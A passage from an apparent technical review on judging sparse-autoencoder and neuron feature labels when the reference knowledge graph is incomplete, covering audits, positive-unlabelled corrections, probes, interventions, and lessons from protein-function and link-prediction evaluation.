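No score calculated from the activations and the labels can distinguish the columns, because they differ only in what is true of the unlabelled inputs. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) states that progress on a related problem is impossible without some assumption about which true instances are labelled.

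Mu and Andreas (2020) faced this ambiguity in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, which studied 512 neurons of a scene-recognition network. The best single label for each neuron, from a list of 1,105 concepts, had an average IoU of only 0.059. Combining up to ten concepts with "and", "or" and "not" raised the average to 0.099. Possible reasons they give for the remaining unexplained behaviour are noisy activations, mistakes by the neurons, and concepts missing from the annotations.

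"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" describes one neuron as "cradle or autobus or fire escape", but concludes from the images that it detects vertical rails, for which the annotations have no label. The method probably also kept the scores low. Scores are measured as intersection over union, and a neuron counts as active on only 0.5% of the image area, so even a neuron that responded only to a concept covering 5% of the area could not score above 0.1.

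To tell such causes apart, a researcher needs either new information about the unlabelled inputs or an experiment on the network.

### Looking in a second source

Suppose a second database records 60% of the concept's true instances, independently of the graph and without false entries. It should confirm about 54 of the 90 labelled activations. If the graph is incomplete, 90 of the 100 unlabelled activations are also true instances, so the database should confirm about 54 of those too. If the feature is poor, it should confirm none of the unlabelled activations.

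The researcher can calculate the 60% from the labelled activations (54 out of 90). Dividing the 54 newly labelled activations by 0.6 then gives an estimate of 90 true instances among the 100.

Like capture-recapture estimates, this calculation depends on the two sources being independent, but both sources often omit the same things. If the second database records only 20% of the instances that the graph lacks, it will label 18 of the unlabelled activations, and the estimate will be 30 instead of 90. A label in a second source is therefore good evidence of a gap in the graph, provided that neither source copied from the other, but a missing label is weak evidence against a gap.

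Logical rules can provide evidence against a supposed gap. BORG (2026), a research group at KAUST, describes a framework that checks whether all the functions predicted for a genome could plausibly coexist in a living organism. Some of its rules limit which groups of organisms can have a given function. If a feature for photosynthesis is active on an animal protein, such a rule would suggest that the feature is wrong rather than the database. But passing the check is only weak evidence that a prediction is correct, because a false annotation can satisfy every rule.

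### A blind audit of the unlabelled activations

In an audit, people look up the truth for a random sample. Suppose a checker examines 50 of the 100 unlabelled activations and finds that 45 are true instances of the concept. At that rate, about 90 of the 100 are true, and the estimated precision is

$$\frac{90 + 100 \times 0.90}{190} \approx 0.95$$

The Wilson interval for 45 out of 50 runs from 0.79 to 0.96, which gives a precision of about 0.89 to 0.98. This range is a little too wide because the formula does not account for the checker having already seen half of the 100. If none of the 50 were true instances, the range would be 0.47 to 0.51. Even ten checks would rule out the poor feature if nine were positive, since precision would then lie between 0.79 and 0.99.

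The audit should be blind, because a checker who expects to find gaps may accept doubtful cases. Researchers can mix the sample with labelled activations and with inputs that don't activate the feature, and hide from the checker which is which. The extra inputs also show how often the checker makes mistakes, but they should be hard cases. For example, if a feature that supposedly represents national capitals really responds to the word "government", its false activations will include texts about regional capitals, which are easier to mistake for national capitals than a text about a lake.

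Some cases will remain undecided, but grading them lets a researcher report a range. In *Combining guilt-by-association and guilt-by-profiling to predict Saccharomyces cerevisiae gene function*, a study of baker's yeast, an expert curator examined 120 predictions that the database lacked. Her grades included "known correct" (for strong published evidence that the database had not captured), "likely true", "unclear" and "unlikely to be true". If a checker of 50 activations found 40 true, 4 false and 6 unclear, precision would lie between 0.89 and 0.96, before allowing for chance.

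The yeast study took the ten highest-scoring new predictions in each of 12 categories. Other audits have also concentrated on high-scoring predictions. The test of *GOtcha*, a program that predicts protein functions, examined 20 sequences with the highest-scoring "false positives". *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction* (2020) asked people to judge only predictions that a model had made with at least 80% confidence.

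Auditing only the strongest unlabelled activations is a sensible way to find new facts, but it can greatly exaggerate how many of the unlabelled activations are gaps in the graph. Suppose the 20 strongest are all true instances, but only half of the other 80 are. Someone who audited only the top 20 would estimate a precision of 1.00, but the true precision is 0.79.

A checker should also record why each label is missing. If the graph's entry lacks the fact, the graph has an instance gap, but if the entry is complete and the program linked the text to a different one, the linking failed. False activations can also show what else a feature responds to. For example, if most of the activations that fail the audit are about volcanoes, the feature probably responds to both capitals and volcanoes.

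This audit does not measure recall. In the incomplete-graph case, only ten of the 9,800 inputs that are unlabelled and inactive are true instances. A random sample of 50 of these inputs would have about a 5% chance of including a true instance.

### Dividing the observed precision by the coverage

If a researcher already knows the coverage, a correction from positive-unlabelled learning can replace the audit. If gaps are random, the chance that an input $x$ carries the label is the coverage $c$ times the chance that it is a true instance. Elkan and Noto rearrange this to get

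$$P(\text{true instance} \mid x) = \frac{P(\text{labelled} \mid x)}{c}$$

For the 190 activating inputs, the observed precision is 0.474. Dividing it by a coverage $c$ of 0.5 gives 0.947, the true precision in the incomplete-graph case. Recall needs no correction, so the corrected F1 is 0.92. If the graph is complete, $c$ is 1 and precision stays at 0.474.

Elkan and Noto also derive an equivalent of the earlier formula for the share of unlabelled activations that are true instances. With a coverage of 0.5 and a true precision of 0.947, it gives 0.90, which matches the 45 out of 50 found in the audit. A researcher with both a coverage estimate and an audit can make the same comparison. A clear disagreement would mean that the estimate is wrong or the gaps are not random.

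The correction fails when the graph's coverage of the instances that activate the feature differs from its average coverage. Suppose the graph records half of all instances but 80% of those that activate the feature, perhaps because the feature responds more often to famous examples. The true precision is then $0.474/0.8$, or 0.59, but dividing by 0.5 still gives 0.95. An audit would reveal the mistake, since only about 11 of the 50 audited activations would be true instances.

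Occasionally the correction gives itself away. Dividing 0.474 by an estimated coverage of 0.4 gives a precision of 1.18, which is impossible.

Elkan and Noto propose a way to estimate $c$ from the data alone. They train a classifier to distinguish labelled from unlabelled examples, then average its output over labelled examples held out of training. If the classifier can recognise true instances with certainty, its output for each of them will be $c$. In an artificial example with 500 true instances, 20% of them labelled, and 1,000 other points, the estimate was 0.193, compared with a true value of 0.2.

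This estimate doesn't solve the problem of the two columns. A classifier that uses only whether the feature is active outputs 0.474 for active inputs and about 0.001 for the rest, so its average over the 100 labelled inputs is 0.43. That is roughly right for the incomplete graph, which has a coverage of 0.5, but far too low for the complete graph in the poor-feature case. The estimate counts every failure to recognise the concept as a gap in the graph. It would be more reliable with a classifier that recognises the concept well, but that is hard to confirm without checking some unlabelled inputs.

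Elkan and Noto also tested their training methods on a real gap. They used 2,453 records from a specialised database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes as positive examples, and 4,906 random Swiss-Prot records as unlabelled examples. Earlier manual work had found that 348 of the unlabelled records belonged in the specialised database. They report that their methods outperformed the best earlier method.

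The more recent paper *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* addresses uneven labels. It explains that existing methods either estimate each example's chance of carrying a label or rely on overly restrictive assumptions, and it proposes a more general assumption. If a graph recorded 80% of famous instances and 20% of obscure ones, a researcher could correct for this by counting each recorded famous instance as 1.25 instances and each recorded obscure one as 5. The researcher would still need to estimate those percentages, and the most direct way is to audit each group.

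### Deleting known entries

Researchers can also delete entries deliberately to measure how much gaps lower a score, but deleting them from the incomplete graph itself doesn't help choose between the two columns. Deleting half of the 100 labels at random would leave about 45 labelled activations and reduce precision to 0.24, whether or not the original graph was complete.

The experiment needs a part of the graph that is close to complete, such as a list whose compilers state that nothing is missing. A good feature should have a precision of about 0.95 there. If deleting half of the labels then lowers its precision to about 0.47, gaps of that size are enough to explain the score in the rest of the graph. If precision is already 0.47 where the records are complete, gaps do not explain the score.

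Škunca and Dessimoz (2015), in *Predictive accuracy of phylogenetic profiling*, used both parts of this design. They wanted to know how much genome data is needed for phylogenetic profiling, which predicts what genes do from the pattern of species that have them. They repeated their analysis with only well-annotated proteins, and again after randomly removing 60% of the available annotations. Their full paper, *Phylogenetic Profiling*, reports that the main conclusions still held.

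The test can mislead because the well-recorded part of the graph may not represent the rest. A feature might respond to famous capitals and miss obscure ones, for example. The test can also mislead because random deletion imitates only random gaps. If editors neglect obscure entries, the researcher should delete mostly obscure entries, and ideally compare several patterns of deletion.

### Waiting for a later release

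A later release of the graph can serve as a test if the researcher lists, before the release, the inputs that activate the feature but lack the label. If the graph is incomplete, some of these inputs should gain the label. If the feature is poor, they should gain it no more often than similar inputs that don't activate the feature.

Biologists have organised contests around this idea. In the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA), research groups predict the functions of proteins that have no experimental annotation. The organisers then wait at least several months for new annotations to reach the databases. *Community-Wide Evaluation of Computational Function Prediction* (Friedberg and Radivojac, 2016) reports that only 866 of 50,000 proteins (1.7%) gained one in the first contest and 3,681 of 100,000 (3.7%) in the second.

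That was enough to compare prediction methods, but it would be too few for most single features. If each of the 90 missing entries in the example had a 1.7% chance of appearing in the next release, we would expect 1.5 of them to appear on average, and there would be a 21% chance that none did.

An activation that stays unlabelled may concern something that nobody has studied. *Negative Example Selection for Protein Function Prediction* had to allow for this when it used human gene annotations from October 2010 to predict which genes lack a function. It counted a prediction as an error if the gene had been annotated with the function by October 2012. The measured error rate was a lower bound, because other genes could have the function without anyone having studied them for it.

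New entries are not a random sample of the missing ones. Friedberg and Radivojac mention that large-scale experiments add many annotations with general terms, and that medical research adds disproportionately many about health. The comparison inputs should therefore be about as well studied as the activating ones. CAFA counts only annotations backed by experiments and treats computational ones as predictions. The same rule would make sense for features, because otherwise the new entries might come from software that learned the same patterns as the network.

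### Untrained models and shuffled labels

Control experiments show which matches would occur without learning or any real connection to the graph. For example, the shuffled-weight control that Simon and Zou used for InterPLM can show that a match reflects training. If neither the trained network nor the control matches a concept, the control does not show whether the model lacks the concept or the graph is too incomplete to reveal it.

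Another control keeps the network and shuffles the labels among the inputs. After each shuffle, the program has to repeat the entire search, including the choice of concept and cut-off, and record the best score. A real match should score higher than nearly all of the best scores from the shuffled labels. Both columns of the table would pass easily, since only 1% of inputs carry the label but 47% of the activating inputs do. The control can detect a chance match, but it can't show whether a real match is incomplete.

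Shuffling can also make a false label look correct. In the earlier example, "married" had a precision of 0.56 for a feature that tracked only the fame of painters. If the program shuffled the 875 marriage records among all 10,000 painters, precision would fall to about 0.09, and "married" would look like a real match. The program should instead shuffle the records among famous painters and among obscure painters separately. Precision would then be 0.56 in every shuffle, the same as in the real data, showing that the match is false.

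### A supervised probe for the concept

A probe, such as the one Dalal and colleagues trained for "toaster", is a simple classifier that detects a concept from all of a layer's activations. If a probe detects capitals accurately but no single SAE feature does, the SAE has probably split the concept or mixed it with others. If the probe fails too, the model may not represent the concept in that layer.

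Gaps in the graph can make a working probe seem to fail. Elkan and Noto showed that a probe trained on a graph with random gaps learns the true probability multiplied by the coverage. If the graph records 40% of capitals, the probe's output for even an unmistakable capital will be about 0.4. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the probe would reject every capital, and a researcher might conclude that the model does not represent capitals. Multiplying the cut-off by the coverage, which gives 0.2 here, corrects this. The ranking of inputs needs no correction because the gaps lower all the outputs by the same factor.

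If coverage is uneven, the probe may learn which facts get recorded instead of which are true. A probe for "married" trained on the painter records would partly detect fame. Testing it on a small set of painters whose marital status someone has checked would reveal this.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Even the shuffled ESM-2 network contained the type of each amino acid. Training the same probe on an untrained network gives a baseline for how well the probe can do from the input, without anything the model learned. If a probe fails, the information may still be in another layer or in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect.

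### Changing the feature and watching the output

In an intervention, researchers set a feature to zero or increase it and measure how the model's output changes. To test a suspected gap, they can compare the effects on labelled and unlabelled activations. Suppose a language model has to name each country's seat of government. If setting the capital feature to zero harms its answers equally for capitals that the graph records and for the unlabelled cases, the feature probably has the same function in both.

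A feature for the word "government" could have the same effect on the same texts, so the effect does not show that "capital" correctly describes what the feature does. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish explanations of what activates a unit from explanations of how it affects the output, and the two can differ. For example, a feature might be active on names of capitals and increase the probability of words about politics.

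An intervention may have no visible effect because other features carry the same information. A large effect can also be misleading if the intervention pushes the network into a state that no real input produces.

Researchers can change the input instead. Mu and Andreas used their descriptions of neurons to choose words or image patches that should activate or suppress particular neurons when pasted into an input. They report that this changed the model's predictions in predictable ways. This kind of test works well for vocabulary gaps. If a neuron detects vertical rails, pasting rails into a picture that contains no cradle, bus or fire escape should activate it, even though the annotations have no word for rails.

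Mu and Andreas also found that a neuron with a good description isn't necessarily useful. In the scene classifier, neurons with better descriptions tended to be active when the model was right (a correlation of 0.31). In a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, such neurons tended to be active when the model was wrong (a correlation of −0.60). The concepts available for that model were mostly single words and parts of speech, so the neurons with the best descriptions were those that relied on shortcuts, such as treating "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction. A neuron that did something more sophisticated might have matched these concepts poorly.

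### How other fields score predictions against incomplete records

Researchers who predict protein functions have argued for years about how much missing records distort their results. If a method predicts a real function that nobody has yet confirmed, the CAFA contest counts the prediction as a false positive. CAFA organisers Friedberg and Radivojac cite a 2013 paper by Dessimoz and colleagues on this "open world problem". An earlier benchmark, *The impact of incomplete knowledge on evaluation* (2009), examined the problem experimentally.

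Friedberg and Radivojac say that the actual impact on CAFA has not been substantial. They attribute this partly to robust scoring, and partly to the possibility that newly discovered functions are unexpected and hard to predict. They refer to a study that they wrote with two colleagues, Jiang, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *The impact of incomplete knowledge on the evaluation of protein function prediction*, which calculates how F1 changes as annotations accumulate. If the new annotations are $\rho$ times as numerous as the old ones and the method finds the same share of both, F1 rises by

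$$\Delta \text{F1} = \text{F1} \cdot \rho \cdot \frac{2R - \text{F1}}{2R + \rho\,\text{F1}}$$

where $R$ is recall. For the feature in the two-column table, F1 is 0.62 and recall is 0.90. If the graph gained as many correct labels as it already has ($\rho = 1$), F1 would rise by 0.30 to 0.92, as in the incomplete-graph case.

But if the feature were active on only half as large a share of the new instances, F1 would rise to 0.69. Jiang and colleagues consider such a drop in recall more realistic for prediction methods, which learn from the old, biased annotations. F1 changed much less when they simulated this drop. SAE training usually doesn't use the annotations, so their reason applies less to SAE features, and the effect of gaps on these features could be closer to the larger figure.

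From simulations and an analysis of real annotations, Jiang and colleagues conclude that gaps can significantly affect measured accuracy but that large evaluations are "almost surprisingly reliable". This is more reassuring for comparisons of methods across many proteins and functions, where errors can average out, than for a single feature, whose label may depend on the records for one concept.

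In link prediction, a program proposes missing triples for a knowledge graph, and gaps in the graph can lower its score even when its proposals are correct. Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, asked a model which sports the 1956 Summer Olympics included. The two recorded test answers, swimming and sailing, each ranked fifth, behind water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping. These four were also correct, but they were missing from the answer set.

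The usual score, mean reciprocal rank, averages 1 divided by the rank of each correct answer, leaving other known answers out of the ranking. The model scored 0.20 on this question, and 0.82 after Yang and colleagues added the missing sports they had found among the top 30 predictions.

They also derived a formula for the expected score when gaps are random. For a question with 43 true answers, 35% of them missing, a perfect model would score about 0.22, and a model that recognises 70% of the true answers would score about 0.19. With differences this small, chance can easily reverse the order of two models. They calculated that keeping the risk of a wrong ranking below 5% would take at least 1,140 questions if the models recognise 70% and 75% of the answers, and at least 28,500 if the rates differ by one percentage point.

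To test the theory, Yang and colleagues needed a graph with no gaps, so they generated an artificial family tree with 192,532 facts and removed some at random. Some stronger models did score lower than weaker ones. The discrepancies between models grew when the missing facts correlated with one model's predictions, and asking more questions would not fix that kind of error.

The difference from the CAFA results may come partly from the scores. Mean reciprocal rank depends heavily on the first few places, so a few missing answers can distort it, while F1 counts everything above a cut-off. Yang and colleagues recommend also reporting a score that gives less weight to the top ranks. Researchers who judge a feature by its top 20 inputs could make a similar check by repeating the comparison with the top 200.

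### Matching results to causes

For most features, a small blind audit is the best first test because it examines the inputs on which the explanations disagree. If most unlabelled activations are true instances, the audit still leaves open whether the entry or the link is at fault. If few are, a probe and an intervention can help distinguish a failure of the model from a failure of the feature-finding method. The table gives the result to expect when a poor match has a single cause, but several causes may be present at once.

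| Test | Model lacks the concept | Method split or blended the concept | Vocabulary gap | Instance gap | Linking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second source | Few new labels | Few new labels for a blended feature | May have the missing class | Many new labels | Many new labels if its links are correct |
| Blind audit | Few true instances | Failures share another concept, if blended | Activations share a property that the graph lacks | Mostly true instances | Mostly true instances, linked to wrong entries |
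| Score where records are complete | Low | Low | Low for every available label | High, and falls when entries are deleted | High only if the links there are correct |
| Later release | Labels appear at the background rate | Labels appear at the background rate | A new class may match | Labels appear faster than the background rate | Little change until someone corrects the links |
| Untrained model or shuffled labels | No better than the control | Often better than the control | Related classes may beat the control | Usually better than the control | Better than the control if enough links are correct |
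| Supervised probe | Fails | Succeeds | Needs new labels first | Succeeds after correction of the cut-off | Succeeds if enough links are correct |
| Intervention | No effect specific to the concept | Affects part of the concept, or other concepts too | Consistent effect with no recorded name | Same effect on labelled and unlabelled activations | Same effect on correctly and wrongly linked inputs |

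## Can features be interpreted without relying on one fixed graph?

Researchers can replace a fixed graph or combine it with others, but each alternative introduces one source of error while removing another.

| Alternative | What it removes | What new error it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Measured properties instead of object names | Missing records, because software computes every value | The measurements may omit the relevant property |
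| Free-text descriptions | The fixed list of classes | The describing model has gaps of its own, which are hard to see |
| Scores that need no reference | Dependence on any records | A high score does not say what the feature means |
| Graphs built or joined with a model's features | Some vocabulary gaps | The graph can repeat the model's mistakes |

### Measured visual properties

Concept induction originally described neurons by the objects in photographs. Object names were no use for *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, which examines networks that classify plants from the background. In earlier work, researchers cut 20-by-20-pixel patches from five positions in agricultural photographs. Most patches showed little or nothing of the plant, but networks could often classify them correctly, with about 91% accuracy on one two-class collection.

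In the new study, a program computed 338 measurements of each patch, in 13 families that cover properties such as edges, colours and textures. The researchers divided the range of each measurement into five equal intervals and recorded in a knowledge graph which interval each patch fell into. DL-Learner then searched this graph for a description of each neuron, such as "a certain texture measurement lies between 0.105 and 0.150".

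The researchers tested each description on the 30% of patches they had held out. A description passed if the patches that fit it activated the neuron significantly more than the others did, with at least a medium effect size. This standard is fairly loose, because at the minimum effect size, a patch that fits the description activates the neuron more strongly than one that doesn't in only about two thirds of pairs.

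The study covered five image collections, four network designs and three depths, which gave 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of measurements. DL-Learner found a description for 77,027 of them. Of these descriptions, 48,013 could be tested, and 27% of those (13,164) passed. Chance cannot explain most of the passes, because 22,332 tests were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 2,400 expected if no description had fitted.

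The average pass rate was 40% in the middle layers, 27% in deeper layers and 12% in the deepest layers tested. Instance gaps cannot explain the decline, because the program computed the same measurements for every patch. A vocabulary gap might explain it, because deep neurons tend to respond to more complex patterns, which edge and texture measurements may not capture. The low pass rate in deep layers is therefore weak evidence that neurons there lack a clear meaning.

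The mix of measurements also changed with depth, because the researchers had asked Claude Sonnet which families to test in each layer. Edge measurements had the highest pass rate (64.5%) but were tested only in the middle layers. The Tamura texture measurements, which describe properties such as coarseness and contrast, allow a fairer comparison because they were tested at all three depths. Their pass rate fell from 55% to 47% and then 34%, so the changing mix does not explain the whole decline.

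Claude's advice also created a vocabulary gap. Claude recommended colour histograms only for early layers, which the study did not examine. So a neuron that responded to green patches could not get a label based on the colour histogram, even though the program had measured the colours.

The equal intervals can also hide information. If one patch has a value of 1 and nearly all the others have values between 0 and 0.2, those others fall into the lowest interval, and no description based on that measurement can separate them. Something similar may have happened with Zernike moments, a family of shape measurements. DL-Learner returned a description for 7,759 combinations that used them, and every description was "Thing", the class that contains everything.

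An accurate description also doesn't show that a network relies on the property. For a collection of flower photographs, the networks classified patches barely better than chance (1.7% compared with 1.0%), yet 28% of the tested descriptions passed. For cassava leaves, where the patches were much more informative to the networks, only 19% passed.

### Free-text descriptions

A language model can describe a feature without choosing from a list of classes. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to image models. Its system, MILAN, learned from people's descriptions of image regions. To discourage vague descriptions, it searches for a phrase that is likely for the regions that activate a neuron but unlikely for image regions in general.

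Free-text descriptions can fill some gaps in a graph's vocabulary. A language model trained on some Inca history could describe the earlier feature for Santiago, Lima and Cusco as "present and former capitals", even if no ontology has that class.

However, a language model also has gaps, and they are harder to find than those in a graph. A researcher can look up a painter in Wikidata and see that the movement is blank. A language model that lacks information about the movement may instead describe something else the painters have in common, such as their nationality, and nothing in the description will show the gap. If the same model then tests the description, as Claude did for InterPLM, the same gap may affect both steps.

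The study of agricultural networks raises the related objection that a description from a vision-language model is only as transparent as the model that wrote it.

Automatic descriptions of SAE features can be a poor match for the concepts that activate those features. *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde, 2025), a small study, turned ontology classes into short texts, translated them and recorded which SAE features of a small Gemma 2 model were active. For the class "Author", three features were active in both English and Chinese. Their automatic descriptions mentioned the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the token "N", none of which has much to do with authors.

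The features themselves were still useful. O'Reilly and colleagues compared classes by their features and checked the similarities against 174 known matches between ontologies. For the longer texts, the correlation was 0.18 using English alone and 0.35 using only the features shared with Chinese. A feature with a bad description can therefore still be meaningful. But the "Author" example covers only three features, and the one they link to comes from the model's first layer, where features tend to track particular words or characters.

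Nearly every feature in some SAEs now has an automatic description. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) found descriptions on the website Neuronpedia for 129,642 of the 131,072 features they used in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*. They had a language model sort the descriptions into types, such as concepts and notation, and a second model agreed with it 92% of the time. Both models read only the descriptions, so their agreement does not show that the descriptions fit the features. Yang and colleagues also warn that automatic names can mislead readers.

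### Scores that need no reference

Researchers can also score features without naming them. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) do this for SAEs trained on three image models in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* They look for pairs of general and specific features, such as "tennis" and "tennis racket", and measure whether the two behave as a parent and child in a hierarchy should. The scores use only activations and embeddings, the lists of numbers a network produces to represent each image.

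The monosemanticity score measures whether the images that activate a feature resemble each other. If $a_i$ is the feature's activation on image $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $e_i$ is the image's embedding, the score is

$$s_m = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\, \text{sim}(e_i, e_j)}{\sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. The score is the average similarity of all pairs of images, with more weight for images that activate the feature strongly.

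The conditional correlation score is the rank correlation between a parent's activation and that of its most active child, calculated over all images that activate at least one child. The correlation should be positive, because strong evidence for a child such as "tennis racket" is also evidence for its parent, "tennis".

Grandien and colleagues found that the average was above zero for every type of SAE, but each type had many groups in which the parent became less active as its children became more active. They call this "soft absorption", as opposed to the "hard absorption" described earlier, in which the parent stays inactive. Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested levels together, reduced hard absorption but still had soft absorption.

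Soft absorption can look like a gap in the graph. Suppose a "capital" feature has activations of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four texts about capitals, and a "city" feature has activations of 7, 5, 3 and 1 on the same texts. The city feature weakens as the capital feature strengthens, giving a rank correlation of −1. If a researcher counts a feature as active at 4 or above, the city feature is active on only two of the four texts, so its recall is 0.5 even if the graph records every city correctly.

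The scores probably miss the worst absorption. For nearly all the SAEs, Grandien and colleagues first had to work out which features were parents and children. They linked two features only if the parent was active in about 90% of cases where the child was, giving more weight to strong activations. If a child usually switches its parent off, the pair doesn't meet this condition and never gets a score. For one type of SAE, the procedure found no pairs in two of the three image models.

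### Why coherence is not a meaning

A high monosemanticity score means that a feature's images are similar according to some network, but it doesn't show what they have in common. In an SAE trained on CLIP, Grandien and colleagues found a parent feature whose children responded to swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. The images don't look much alike, but the English word "pool" is used for all of them. CLIP places them close together because it learned from captions.

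The similarity measure appears to use embeddings from CLIP, the same model the SAE was trained on. If CLIP places two different things close together, a feature that responds to both will therefore look coherent. An independent image model might give the "pool" feature a much lower score, but researchers would then have to decide which model's similarity scores to trust.

A low score is ambiguous too, because the concept may be broad or the feature may be noise. Photographs of animals are less alike than photographs of roosters, so a good "animal" feature gets a lower score than a "rooster" feature. Grandien and colleagues use these scores to measure how general a feature is. But in one SAE design with a built-in hierarchy, child features had lower scores than their parents, which would suggest that they were more general. The images that most activated some of these child features had no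 recognisable concept in common.

Grandien and colleagues tested whether more specific concepts get higher monosemanticity scores by scoring the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The more specific class scored higher in 94% of parent-child pairs. This supports the measure, but the test relied on a human-made class hierarchy.

### Graphs built from a model's own features

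Researchers can also build a new graph with features as its nodes. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) did this in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, using a biology textbook and two layers of a Gemma language model. They first removed features for punctuation and other general patterns by comparing the biology book with textbooks on history and geology. They linked features that tended to be active in the same sentences and used software to write a short phrase for each link. They also built a second graph showing how features in one layer appear to contribute to features in the next.

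This kind of graph has a node for every feature that passes the filter, so no feature goes unmatched because an editor forgot an entry. But its links describe associations in the model's activity, and the phrases on those links are also automatically generated descriptions. If the model associates two things wrongly, the graph will include the mistake.

Winnicki and colleagues tested whether the graph reflected the book's structure. Features active in different chapters occupied different regions of the graph, and the four sections on the respiratory system overlapped but had distinct centres. The software did not use chapter labels to arrange the graph, but Winnicki and colleagues acknowledge that chapter divisions played a part in the filter, which favoured features concentrated in particular parts of the book.

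This makes the test partly circular. Suppose only 10% of the active features each concentrate in one chapter, and the filter keeps only those. The graph will then separate the chapters neatly, even though the other 90% don't concentrate in any one chapter. Linking features by shared sentences also helps separate the chapters, because each sentence belongs to only one chapter. A graph of ordinary words linked in the same way might separate them too, so it would be a useful baseline. Another good test would be to choose the features using one biology textbook and check the graph against another.

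### Joining graphs that people have already built

If one graph lacks a class, another may have it. To use both, a program has to recognise that "trainstation" in the graph NELL means the same as "RailwayStation" in DBpedia. Yang and colleagues use SAE features for this. A language model reads each class name along with some of its members, and the program averages the features that are active on the name. It then multiplies each feature by a weight for rarity:

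$$\text{weight} = \log \frac{N}{1 + n}$$

where $N$ is the number of classes and other symbols in the comparison and $n$ is the number that activate the feature. With 1,000 symbols, a feature active on 999 of them gets a weight of zero, and one active on nine gets 4.6. The program matches the classes whose weighted features are most similar.

The weighting is essential because without it, a feature described as "mathematical or programming notation" was among the five largest contributors to 99% of the matches examined. After weighting, two features for railways and stations accounted for 93% of the similarity between "trainstation" and "RailwayStation". A comparison based on the same model's raw activations had ranked the correct class fifth.

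The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the correct class, using a Gemma 2 model. A score of 1 means the correct class always ranked first.

| Graphs | Words and letters only | Raw activations | Weighted SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELL to DBpedia | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.976 |
| YAGO to Wikidata | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.962 |

The SAE features did best, but simply comparing the text already gave good results. The tests were also easier than filling a real vocabulary gap, because every class had a counterpart in the other graph. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the program could recognise when there is no counterpart, which it would have to do in practice.

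The method also depends on what the language model can read. The method did no better than chance on three chemical notations that the model cannot read, although the notations can describe the same molecules. A match may therefore fail because the model cannot read the data. The model may also have seen some of the public test data in training, so a successful match may reflect memorization.

Wrong matches can spread when a program joins more than two graphs. If it matches "harbour" in one graph to "river" in another and then merges everything connected to either, all the harbour and river classes end up in one group. Yang and colleagues tried merging statements of the same 489 mathematical problems from four proof systems. On average, 98% of the links were correct, but they covered only 64% of the statements. The merge produced 758 groups instead of 489, mostly because links were missing.

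### When a model fills the gaps in its own reference

If a language model adds missing facts to a graph, and researchers then use that graph to interpret the same model's features, the graph and the features may agree because they share a mistake. The earlier example with 10,000 inputs shows how much this could matter. In the poor-feature case, the complete graph listed 100 true instances, and the feature was active on 90 of them and on 100 other inputs.

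Suppose researchers mistake those 100 activations for gaps in the graph and use the model to check them. The model makes the same errors as its feature, so it wrongly accepts 80 of the 100. For comparison, the last column shows the result if a source whose errors are unrelated to the model's adds false labels to a random 1% of the unlabelled inputs.

| | Original graph | After the model adds 80 labels | After 99 random false labels |
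|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled inputs | 100 | 180 | 199 |
| Labelled inputs that activate the feature | 90 | 170 | 91 |
| Measured precision | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Measured recall | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| True precision | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Random errors lower F1, but shared errors raise it to 0.92, the same score the good feature gets with a complete graph. A researcher who saw only the new score would conclude that gaps in the graph had caused the low score and that the model had filled them.

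Using a different model to fill the gaps reduces this risk but does not remove it, because language models learn from much of the same text. Measurements such as those in the agricultural study are safer because the program calculates them from the pixels, and a network's mistakes cannot affect them.

Researchers could hide some known facts and check whether the model restores them correctly, but this test may overestimate the model's accuracy. Graphs tend to record famous things, which language models are also most accurate about. A model that restores 95% of the hidden facts correctly could still be wrong about many of the obscure facts that the graph lacks.

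A simple precaution is to mark every fact that a model added and calculate each score with and without those facts. In the example, F1 would be 0.92 with them and 0.62 without. The difference comes entirely from the 80 added labels, so people would know to check those.
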